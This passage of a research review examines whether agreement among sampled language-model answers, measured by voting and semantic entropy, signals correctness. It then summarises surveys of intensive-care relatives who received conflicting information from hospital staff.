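Self-consistency works only if the software can tell which answers match. That is easy with numbers and multiple-choice letters, but a simple text comparison would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as rivals. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to solve this problem. The software draws several answers to a question x. A smaller language model then compares them in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c | x), the probability of that meaning, and calculates

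SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

with the sum taken over all the groups. The result is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three meanings is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers have the same meaning, with a combined probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

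Some companies don't reveal the probabilities behind their models' answers, so Farquhar and colleagues also use a version of their entropy measure that replaces those probabilities with the share of samples in each group. In this version, three samples that agree have an entropy of 0, and a two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.64.

Semantic entropy is a warning score, which a system can use to decline a question, look something up or tell the user to take care. Unlike a vote, it doesn't select an answer. The score depends on grouping the answers sensibly. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

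Semantic entropy also misses shared errors, since it is zero when every sample repeats the same mistake. The statistical reason, according to *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), is that semantic entropy measures only the part of total uncertainty that remains when one takes the model as given. The other part is uncertainty about the model itself.

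### Judgements and long texts

Jury theorems assume that one option is correct before anyone votes, so they don't apply to questions of judgement. If seven of ten samples advise someone to take a lower-paid job near their parents, 70% is an estimate of how often the model gives that advice, not the chance that the advice is right. Drawing a thousand samples would only make that estimate more precise.

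Sasahara and colleagues judge whether voting suits a question by asking whether it has a true answer. Whether two drugs interact does, while whether a policy is fair usually depends on values. A system that settled questions of fairness by an internal vote could hide legitimate disagreement from millions of users. Voting also fails when a question is ambiguous. The population of Paris, for example, can mean that of the city or the metropolitan area, and votes on different questions can't sensibly be added together.

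Long answers are hard to compare as a whole because two reports of a thousand words almost never agree on everything. Farquhar and colleagues therefore break a text into separate factual claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers them afresh several times. The software then scores the claim by calculating the semantic entropy of the answers to each question and averaging it over the questions. This lets a system flag one doubtful date in an otherwise stable biography.

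A new text built from the claims that win a majority can contradict itself. In this invented example, a tenant owes a fee only if the contract is valid and the tenant broke it.

| Sample | Is the contract valid? | Did the tenant break it? | Does the tenant owe the fee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every sample is consistent, yet taking the majority answer to each question gives the result that the tenant broke a valid contract and owes nothing. Theorists of collective choice call this the doctrinal paradox. A system can avoid it by choosing one complete answer, or by voting on the premises and working out the conclusion from them. These two methods can give different results. Here, most samples conclude that the tenant owes nothing, but the premises that win a majority imply that the fee is due.

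### When the minority is right

A vote discards the correct answer whenever most samples make the same mistake. It also leaves out the reasons behind each answer. Suppose ten instances review a patient's prescriptions. Nine report no problem, and the tenth reports a dangerous interaction and quotes the warning from the drug's label. The nine reports are weak evidence against the quotation, because those instances may have missed the warning or never received the label. A vote would discard the warning, but someone could check the label to see whether the tenth instance is right.

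Even when nobody can check, a bare majority may be the wrong threshold. If missing a dangerous interaction does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should warn the user whenever the probability of an interaction exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. One warning in ten sampled answers could be enough. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), the best threshold also depends on how strongly the voters' errors are correlated. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that the system keep the warning visible when a minority answer points to a potentially serious risk, even if it presents a single reconciled answer.

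## Tests of whether agreeing answers are correct

In 2026, several teams asked models the same questions many times and checked the answers against an answer key. In most tests, answers with high agreement were right more often than answers with low agreement. But the difference was sometimes small, and for many of the mistakes, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

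Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected for an assignment. They used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Others came from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

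Ding measured the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 would mean the two were unrelated. It was higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), probably because wrong answers can be spread across about a thousand numbers on AIME but only three options on GPQA.

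The table shows what this meant on GPQA. The last column is calculated from Ding's other figures.

| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong when agreement was at least 80% | Wrong when agreement was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

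Agreement was most useful as a sign of correctness for the mid-sized model, mini, especially when it was prompted to reason step by step. The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the highest average agreement (89%), but its majority answer was right slightly less often than mini's (48% against 52%). Nearly half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding suggests that the final stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but did not test this.

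Ding calls GPT-4.1 a frontier model, but it dates from April 2025. The students also wrote their own prompts and did not record exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison using known model versions and a fixed prompt on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 and mini were both 48% accurate, and GPT-4.1 again had the higher average agreement, 89% against 82%.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, mini's majority accuracy on 48 questions fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. Mini's majority answer had the same content under every ordering for only 35% of the questions. Both models also picked option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Fifty samples that all choose "C" may therefore partly reflect a bias toward certain letters, which sampling the same prompt again would not reveal.

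### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, at least 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, then compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a majority vote on each question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

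Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. In an invented example, a model answers five questions. On three of them, it is right 20% of the time and one wrong answer is the most common. On the other two, it is right 60% of the time. A single sample is therefore right 36% of the time on average. A vote over many samples will almost always get the first three questions wrong and the last two right, which raises the average to about 40%.

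For these models, agreement did not show which questions to put to a vote, so a system could not use it to avoid the damage. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. It was right 27.7% of the time when agreement was between 50% and 75%, and 33.9% of the time when agreement was below 50%. Llama's accuracy was slightly lower at the highest level of agreement (28.6%) than at the lowest (30.4%). Qwen provides the better test because Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

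The system also could not use the probability the model gave its chosen option to decide which of several conflicting samples to trust. In a further test with Qwen, the chosen answer typically had odds of hundreds of millions to one over the nearest alternative, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. The reasoning had apparently settled the choice before the model wrote the answer letter. Right answers had somewhat better odds than wrong ones on average across the whole set, but Bahuguna found no detectable difference between right and wrong answers to the same question.

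### Reasoning leaves fewer errors but concentrates them

To isolate the effect of the long reasoning that recent models write before they answer, Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with it switched on and off. Both models in each mode, plus four other open models, answered each of 1,171 problems from five question sets eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

In all ten comparisons (two models on five question sets), switching reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. The median rise was 0.13. For the larger model, the chance rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA.

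Each model was compared with itself, so differences in size or training data cannot explain the result, but the kind of question might. The models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so their remaining errors could have come from questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One comparison had too few such questions, but in the other nine, reasoning still concentrated the errors, with a median rise in concentration of 0.12.

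A preference for particular option letters is also an unlikely explanation, since both modes used the same model and the same options. Reasoning might strengthen or weaken such a preference, but the effect also appeared on mathematics problems without options. On MATH-500, the larger model gave 542 distinct answers with reasoning off and 334 with it on.

Concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which this mattered. The share of questions that a model got right in fewer than half of its samples fell from 37% to 14% on average. Voting found the right answer to 9.8% of these questions for the study's reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. On MATH-500, voting cut the error rate by about a quarter in both groups.

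Agreement also remained good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On MATH-500, AUROC was 0.92 and 0.94 for the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on, and 0.95 and 0.96 with it off. On the other four sets, it was 0.81 and 0.83 with reasoning on, and 0.87 and 0.89 with it off.

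Models sometimes guess correctly on multiple-choice tests, which lowers the highest AUROC a measure can reach. Gemma-3-12B, one of the other models, was right on 38.6% of its GPQA answers. If it guessed evenly among the four options whenever it did not know the answer, about half of its right answers were lucky. No measure based on the model's own output could separate these from unlucky guesses, so the best possible AUROC would be about 0.74, compared with 0.61 for agreement.

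Bahuguna found that agreement did not indicate when voting would help, which Althoubi attributes to concentrated errors. This can be only part of the explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model, so their errors must have been concentrated for some other reason.

### Where agreement on wrong answers comes from

Zhang and colleagues found that stable preferences for particular wrong answers explained nearly all the agreement among wrong samples in five open models. They estimated these preferences from some runs of a question, simulated independent samples with the same preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in a run they had left out.

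The five open models all received a fixed prompt, whereas the students who collected Ding's data each wrote their own. For the GPT-4.1 models in that data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The varied prompts may explain the difference, because they may have led a model to different wrong answers. The simulation averaged over runs, so it would miss this. Zhang and colleagues found that letting preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the missing agreement on AIME. They could not rule out a real difference between the two groups of models, because the groups were sampled differently.

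Prompt differences may also explain why even a large majority could change. Zhang and colleagues paired runs of 50 samples in which GPT-4.1 mini had answered the same question for different parts of the assignment. The most common answer differed in 40% of pairs on GPQA and 82% on AIME. Even when at least 98% of samples agreed in one GPQA run, the other run had a different most common answer 17% of the time. Such a reversal would have been very unlikely if every sample had used exactly the same prompt. A system that samples only one wording can therefore estimate the model's usual answer to that wording very reliably and still miss a contradiction that a user would find by rephrasing the question.

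### Mistakes that every sample repeats

The most direct evidence that agreeing answers can be wrong comes from counting the errors that a model repeats in every sample. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, then sampled each model three more times per question. They checked every apparent error by hand, which left 99 usable questions. All three extra samples repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

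Asking a model how confident it was gave a better warning of errors than sampling it again. The confidence stated with each answer had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement, though these figures are imprecise because there were so few errors. Stated confidence also depended on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent ways, stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. Averaging confidence with agreement gave no reliable improvement.

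Tan and colleagues measured how repeated errors change with model size. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on trivia and school science. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but the number of errors repeated in all 15 samples stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of mistakes as models grow.

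Semantic entropy, the warning score based on how many different meanings the samples express, detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 in four of their models. On repeated errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, about as well as chance or worse. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports similar results for hallucinations, or invented facts. Across twelve combinations of model and question set, disagreement between runs detected unstable hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 and stable ones with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55.

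These contrasts are partly true by definition, because both studies sorted errors by whether the samples disagreed and then tested whether disagreement could detect them. A deployed system makes both kinds of error. *The Detectability Gap* also reports a result for the two kinds mixed together, for one model, LLaDA, and the AUROC is only 0.61 to 0.66. Disagreement can expose many invented facts, but it catches fewer when the model often invents the same thing twice.

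### The same mistakes in different models

A second model can often catch errors that repeated samples of the first miss, because the two may make different mistakes. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

When two models both miss a question, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this in a comparison of more than 350 models, and found that it happened more often with more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on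 98.4%.

These results are compatible with the low figure from Tan and colleagues, who included questions that the second model got right, while the other two studies covered only questions that the models being compared got wrong. A second model helps mainly when it can correctly answer questions that the first gets wrong.

Ding also found shared errors between models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered 46 of the same GPQA questions. They both missed 14 of these and gave the same wrong answer to 10. Given how often each model picks each letter, about five matches would be expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer to 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be chance. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since Ding thinks a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or mislabelled.

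Even a large group of models can all fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so any system that picks one of their answers, by a vote or any other rule, would fail on those problems too. Chen calculates that the correlations between pairs of models would predict a rate of only about 2%. Averages over pairs can therefore understate how often all the models fail together.

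*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event makes most forecasts wrong, but human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Models that give the same answer may also give different reasons for it, so a doctor who sees two models agree on a diagnosis should not assume that they used the same evidence. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time. But on average, about 9% of the medical concepts that either model cited appeared in both explanations. More consistent answers also tended to come with less faithful explanations, meaning ones that matched the real basis of the answer less well (a correlation of −0.47).

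### Ranking, withholding and correcting

Agreement between answers may be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) separates three uses of agreement that researchers often treat as one: ranking answers by how likely they are to be right, withholding doubtful ones, and replacing wrong answers with better ones.

In one experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempted 30 household tasks in a text game. The software checked each action by rewording the prompt and measuring how often the model chose the same action again. Successful attempts almost always had higher agreement than failed ones (AUROC 0.99). But identifying doubtful actions did not give the model better ones, so the system completed the same 11 tasks as it did without the checks, while calling the model 4.6 times as often.

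Sethi expresses the value of corrections as a formula. Suppose the software flags a share f of all answers and replaces them. If a share e of the flagged answers are wrong, replacement repairs a share r of those, and it spoils a share h of the flagged answers that were right, then accuracy changes by

f × (e × r − (1 − e) × h)

For example, the software might flag 20% of answers, of which 60% are wrong. If replacing the flagged answers corrects a third of the wrong ones (20% of those flagged) and spoils a quarter of the right ones (10% of those flagged), accuracy rises by 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1), or 2 percentage points. Even a perfect ranking of answers would not raise accuracy this way if replacement never corrected a wrong answer.

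The formula also explains why some tests of these systems cannot show a significant benefit. Sethi gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60 arithmetic word problems, and it got only four wrong. A correction method could therefore improve at most four answers, but a statistically significant result required six improvements. The methods that used agreement to decide whether to replace an answer never replaced one, so their lack of benefit on these problems was not evidence against correction in general.

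Withholding answers with low agreement worked better. In a run on 236 arithmetic problems with four samples each, the majority answer was right 83.5% of the time. Among the 60% of problems with the most agreement, it was right about 97% of the time, so more than a third of the remaining answers were wrong. A system that showed the high-agreement answers and checked or withheld the rest would not have produced more right answers, but the user would have seen far fewer wrong ones.

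Stopping sampling once enough answers agree can also save computation. In Ding's simulation, this reduced the average number of samples per question from 50 to 20 without changing how often the majority was wrong. If the first ten samples give the same wrong answer, the next forty will probably repeat it, so stopping early is unlikely to change the majority answer. A system that sent low-agreement questions to a larger model reached a majority accuracy of at most 36%, compared with 40% for always using GPT-4.1 mini, because the larger model was no more accurate on these questions.

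Stopping early is safe only if each sample has finished its reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly interrupted reasoning models to ask for an answer and recorded when the answers first agreed. In half of the runs, the answers agreed within the first tenth of the reasoning, and the agreed answer was then right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the models were left to finish. During that first tenth, two wordings of the request produced different answers 54% of the time. The models had apparently not reached a stable conclusion, even though they gave matching answers when asked repeatedly in the same wording.

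### When disagreement is more informative

When a model's samples nearly always agree, disagreement is more informative than agreement. In Ding's test of Claude Opus 4.7 on 48 GPQA questions, for example, the majority answer was right on 58% of all the questions and on only 64% of those with at least 80% agreement. The published percentages imply that the model got five of the other six questions wrong. An accuracy of 58% is low for such a recent model. Ding asked for direct answers and drew only ten samples per question, so the figures may not describe normal use.

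The same pattern appeared in Sethi's 60 arithmetic problems. Three further samples all agreed with DeepSeek's first answer on 58 of them, and 56 of those answers (97%) were right, compared with 93% of first answers overall. The first answer was wrong on both problems where at least one sample disagreed, but these were only half of the four errors.

Agreement indicates correctness only when the model is fairly accurate to begin with. Bahuguna's Llama model was close to guessing, and its answers were no worse when agreement was low. Disagreement is also weak evidence about correctness when a question is ambiguous or a matter of judgement, because the samples may differ for good reasons.

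When a model is more accurate, its consistent answers are more likely to be right, but it can still repeat the same errors. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by a different Zhang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about finance. Both models were right about nine times in ten. They repeated 60% of their errors in at least 80% of the reworded versions of a question. If nearly all their right answers were equally stable, a stable answer would be wrong about 6% of the time, compared with the 48% that Ding found for GPT-4.1 on harder questions. But a system that relied on disagreement to warn its users would still have missed most of the errors.

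None of these studies tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. These newer models probably make even fewer errors on the same questions, but the share of their errors that recur in every sample is unknown. That share has varied widely by task for the models tested so far, so a developer would have to measure it on the questions users actually ask.

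## Surveys of intensive-care families who received conflicting information

Even when disagreement is a good warning of an error, showing it to people helps only if they respond well. For more than two decades, researchers have asked relatives of intensive-care patients how they responded to conflicting information from hospital staff. Like a user with two contradictory answers, these relatives usually lack the expertise to tell which is right, although they hear from several people rather than one AI system.

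### Patients who cannot speak and staff who change

Many patients in intensive care units (ICUs) cannot talk to staff or take part in decisions because of severe illness, delirium or sedation, according to *Families of patients in ICU* (Scott, Thomson and Shepherd, 2019), a review of 43 publications. Staff therefore ask relatives to speak for the patient.

Relatives' role in end-of-life decisions varies by country. Pochard, Azoulay and colleagues (2001), in *Symptoms of anxiety and depression in family members of intensive care unit patients*, cite research from that period in which US families took part in 70% to 80% of these decisions, while European doctors informed families of about half of them. Staff discussed withholding or withdrawing treatment with the relatives of about 7% to 12% of all patients admitted.

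A family may meet many staff. *Medical Professionals' Treatment Decisions for Critical Patients With Ambiguous Treatment Wishes* (2025) describes cases in which an ICU specialist and a doctor from another department both treat the patient and nobody is in overall charge. Doctors and nurses may also disagree about the right treatment. Staff interviewed for *Critical care physician cognitive task analysis* said their teams changed every two to four weeks, and that colleagues often left out important information when handing over at the end of a shift.

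Nurses spend the most time with families and often explain the patient's prognosis informally. But their colleagues often leave them out of formal discussions about it, according to *Surgical intensive care unit clinician estimates of the adequacy of communication*. A family can therefore hear different accounts on the same afternoon from a nurse who missed part of a handover and a doctor who has just seen a new scan, even if both accurately report what they know.

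### How many relatives notice contradictions

*Meeting the Needs of Intensive Care Unit Patient Families* (Azoulay and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 920 relatives of 637 patients in 43 French units. One of the seven predictors of satisfaction it found was that relatives had perceived no contradictions in what staff told them.

Pochard and colleagues report the same numbers of units, patients and relatives, so the two papers almost certainly describe one survey and are not independent evidence. Relatives filled in a questionnaire between the third and fifth day after the patient's admission, and 105 of them (11.7%) answered yes when asked whether they had received contradictory information.

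In *Limited family members/staff communication in intensive care units*, Rusinova, Kukal and colleagues (2014) asked a similar question in 22 Czech and Slovak units in 2007. Of 405 relatives, 70 (17.4%) reported receiving contradictory information.

*Consistency of communication among intensive care unit staff* (Hwang, Yagoda and colleagues, 2014) asked relatives for more detail about conflicting information. It covered two units at a university hospital, one for general medical patients and one for patients with conditions such as brain injuries. All 193 eligible patients had survived their stay in the unit, and 124 had a relative who completed the questionnaire. Thirty-one relatives (25.0%) had noticed inconsistent information at least once. The published percentages correspond to 14 of 45 relatives in the medical unit and 17 of 79 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

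Twelve of the 31 had noticed inconsistencies more than once, and 23 said they had occurred in the first 48 hours. Doctors may still be working out what is wrong at that stage, so some later accounts may have been corrections of earlier ones.

| Survey | Relatives | Period covered | Reported conflicting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochard and colleagues | 920 in France | Up to the third to fifth day after admission | 11.7% |
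| Rusinova and colleagues | 405 in the Czech and Slovak Republics | Up to the third day in the unit or later | 17.4% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 124 at one hospital | The whole stay | 25.0% |

Hwang and colleagues may have found a higher figure because of their questions, not because their hospital was worse. They asked about the whole stay, which gave relatives more time to notice a conflict, and about "inconsistent" information, a broader term than "contradictory".

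Few of the 31 relatives who noticed inconsistencies reported harm. Six (19.4%) said the inconsistencies had affected their satisfaction, and three (9.7%) said the inconsistencies had made decisions difficult. Hwang and colleagues give a margin of error of 11 percentage points for the second figure, which would put the lower end of the range below zero. A formula better suited to small numbers gives a range of about 3% to 25%.

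The three people who found decisions harder were 2.4% of everyone surveyed. But some of the 31 may not have had a difficult decision to make, since all these patients survived intensive care and staff bring up withdrawing treatment with only a minority of families. The survey therefore cannot show how often contradictions make such decisions harder for the relatives who face them.

### Consistency and satisfaction

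Many later surveys use a standard questionnaire, the FS-ICU 24, in which relatives rate 24 aspects of care and communication, including how consistent the information about the patient's condition was. Researchers convert the answers to a scale on which 0 is poor, 25 fair, 50 good, 75 very good and 100 excellent.

Haave, Bakke and Schröder (2021), in *Family satisfaction in the intensive care unit, a cross-sectional study from Norway*, analysed answers from 57 relatives of patients in two units. Consistency of information had an average rating of 62.3, the third lowest of the 24 ratings, above only the frequency of conversations with doctors (46.5) and the relatives' sense of control over care (55.7). The consistency rating was still midway between "good" and "very good", and relatives were very satisfied overall.

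To find out which questions mattered most, Haave and colleagues compared each question's rating with its correlation with overall satisfaction. Two questions stood out, one about consistency and one about how well staff explained what was happening to the patient and why. Both ratings correlated strongly with overall satisfaction, but only eight relatives rated each as excellent. This measures importance only indirectly, since nobody asked the relatives which aspects mattered most. The overall score also included the consistency rating, so the two would have correlated to some extent anyway.

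Relatives in a more recent Japanese survey were more satisfied with the consistency of the information they received. *The Validity and Reliability of a Japanese Version of the Family Satisfaction* (Takahashi, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) analysed questionnaire answers from 315 relatives at seven hospitals. The average rating for consistency was 74.0, and only 12 people rated it fair or poor. A relative who noticed one conflict in two weeks may still rate the information as good overall, so a good rating does not rule out a contradiction.

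Not every survey links consistency to satisfaction. Hunziker, McHugh and Sarnoff-Lee (2012), in *Predictors and correlates of dissatisfaction with intensive care*, surveyed 449 relatives in nine units at a US hospital. Six aspects of the stay were independently linked to overall dissatisfaction, including the completeness of information but not its consistency. Relatives who were dissatisfied with completeness had 4.4 times the odds of being dissatisfied overall.

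This may be consistent with the French result. In the Japanese survey, ratings of completeness and consistency had a correlation of 0.75. When two ratings are this strongly correlated, a statistical model that includes both may keep one as a predictor and drop the other. An incomplete account can also seem contradictory once another staff member fills in what was missing.

### What relatives do with conflicting accounts

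Interviews can show reactions that ratings miss, but they involve too few people to show how common each reaction is. In *Death Notification in Italian Critical Care Unites and Emergency Services*, a woman called Marta said that she heard from a different nurse each time and got different information, so she and her brother decided to go to the hospital to ask what was happening to their father. Another participant, Angela, said that "each doctor gave me a different interpretation", with some seeing improvement and others saying that nothing could be done.

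A third participant in the Italian study, Lorena, felt welcomed by the first doctor who phoned her. When things changed in the days before her father's death, she went looking for that doctor. She may have chosen well, but a kind manner is weak evidence that a doctor has the latest or most accurate information.

For *Informational Support to Family Members of Intensive Care Unit Patients*, Gaeeni, Farahani and colleagues (2014) interviewed 19 relatives and 12 nurses in Iran. Some relatives asked anyone they could find. One mother, who believed that people were lying to her about her son's survival, questioned guards and service workers as well as nurses and doctors. The researchers found that relatives cared little about whether a source was reliable when they first heard of the admission, but after the initial shock they looked for specialists they considered honest.

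Relatives who ask more staff may still not learn which answer is right, since three nurses who agree may all be repeating what they heard at the same handover. Speaking to staff from different teams may give a relative more independent opinions, but also more contradictions.

Sorting out contradictory information can take relatives a lot of work. *Relatives to Critically Ill Patients Have No Sense of Coherence* reports interviews with six relatives. One described a new doctor every day and 47 names to remember, with no idea whom to call. The researchers identified responsibility for coordination as one of three main themes.

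*Experience of relatives in the first three months*, a study of families after intensive care, gives an example of anger caused by conflicting information. One relative recalled that ICU staff had expected to remove the patient's tracheostomy, a breathing tube through the neck, but staff on the next ward said that the patient would never swallow or eat again. A man in the Iranian study said that differing interpretations had sometimes made his family more hopeful and sometimes more disappointed.

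Some relatives do not look for another opinion. One participant in the study of life after intensive care said they had to rely fully on the doctors and nurses because they lacked expertise. Distrust can also stop people from asking. Scott and colleagues describe an interview study in which relatives who did not trust staff hesitated to ask questions and found it harder to cope. Relatives who stop asking lose the chance to learn whether two accounts really conflict.

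### Trust and honesty

Few researchers have measured relatives' trust in ICU staff directly. *Surrogate Trust in the Intensive Care Unit* (Kazi, Chun and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study comparing relatives' trust in ICU doctors with their trust in the healthcare system. According to the paper, most earlier research on trust in doctors took place outside hospital wards, with patients who could speak for themselves. *Predictors of Medical Mistrust Among Surrogate Decision-Makers of Patients in the ICU* (Vasher, Laux and colleagues, 2024) is a pilot study begun because nobody knew how common mistrust was among these relatives or what made it more likely. It looked for social and demographic causes, not the effects of contradictory information.

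The Japanese survey provides indirect evidence because it includes separate ratings for honesty and competence, the two parts of trust. Ratings of consistency correlated at 0.78 with the perceived honesty of the information, the highest correlation for any question. The correlation with doctors' skill and competence was 0.60, only slightly higher than the 0.55 for the atmosphere of the waiting room. The link with competence may therefore reflect little more than families' general impression of the unit.

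The link with honesty is stronger, but it could run in either direction. Relatives who hear two different accounts may conclude that somebody is hiding the truth, or relatives who already suspect staff of dishonesty may pay more attention to small differences. Participants in a Brazilian study, *Needs of family members of patients in intensive care*, reported both disagreements within the medical team and a feeling that the doctor was insincere, but the study does not show that one caused the other.

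Consistent information might also help relatives accept bad news. Ozgultekin, Yilmaz Altuntas and Birtan (2025) interviewed 23 relatives at a Turkish hospital in late 2024 for *Interpersonal Communication in Intensive Care Units*, and concluded that consistent information can maintain trust even when the news is negative. However, they excluded relatives of patients at severe risk of death, so the interviews are weak evidence that this holds for the worst news.

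### Anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress

Pochard and colleagues gave relatives a standard questionnaire. Of the 836 who completed it, 69.1% had symptoms of anxiety and 35.4% had symptoms of depression. After adjustment for other factors, relatives who perceived contradictions had 1.67 times the odds of depressive symptoms of those who did not. If 35% of relatives who perceived no contradictions had depressive symptoms, about 47% of those who perceived contradictions would have them. The researchers found no such link with anxiety.

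The evidence for the link with depression is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.01 to 2.75, so the data are compatible with almost no difference, and the researchers tested many possible factors. Rusinova and colleagues also asked about contradictions but did not find a link with anxiety or depression. The only aspect of staff behaviour they could link to lower anxiety was longer conversations with the family.

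Even if the French survey's link between contradictory information and depression is real, the depression may have come first. Relatives answered all the questions at one time, so the survey could not show whether the contradictions came before the symptoms. Pochard and colleagues suggest that depression may impair understanding, which could make compatible statements seem contradictory. They also cite research linking depression to black-and-white thinking. A depressed relative might therefore hear "she is stable" and "she could still die" as contradictory, although both can be true.

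There is even less evidence on post-traumatic stress. The 2022 review *Improving the intensive care experience from the perspectives of different stakeholders* links unsatisfactory communication to symptoms of post-traumatic stress and, in bereaved relatives, to prolonged, severe grief. But unsatisfactory communication can mean many things besides contradiction, such as rushed or cold conversations.

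Takahashi and colleagues followed up about half of their respondents six months later. Relatives who had been less satisfied with how the unit met their information needs had more anxiety, but satisfaction did not correlate significantly with symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The satisfaction scores combine several questions, so they do not isolate the effect of consistent information. Relatives who found the experience most painful may have been less willing to complete a second questionnaire.

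### Why a perceived contradiction may not be real

The surveys count contradictions that relatives perceived, not those that staff made. Pochard and colleagues acknowledge that some relatives may have reported contradictions because they had misunderstood what staff told them. In the Czech and Slovak study, about 62% of the relatives interviewed by a doctor did not show an adequate understanding of the patient's diagnosis, treatment and prognosis.

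The tracheostomy case shows how hard it can be to tell whether two forecasts conflict. The relative heard a hopeful forecast from one department and a bleak one from another, but the first was about a breathing tube and the second was about eating, so both could have been true. The patient's condition may also have changed between conversations, in which case each forecast may have been reasonable when staff made it.

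Staff may also cause apparent contradictions by deliberately withholding information. Nurses in the Iranian study described revealing bad news gradually to protect relatives. One said she might first tell a family that the patient was in a coma and that they would have to wait a day or two. Others said hospital rules or doctors' wishes limited what they could tell families. If a doctor then gives the full prognosis, the family hears two conflicting accounts, even though the doctor and nurse may agree about the patient.

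Relatives can also miss real contradictions. A son who visits every evening and always meets the same nurse may never learn that two doctors disagree about his father's treatment. To measure actual contradictions, researchers would have to record what each staff member said and compare the statements, allowing for changes in the patient's condition.

### Satisfaction and the quality of decisions

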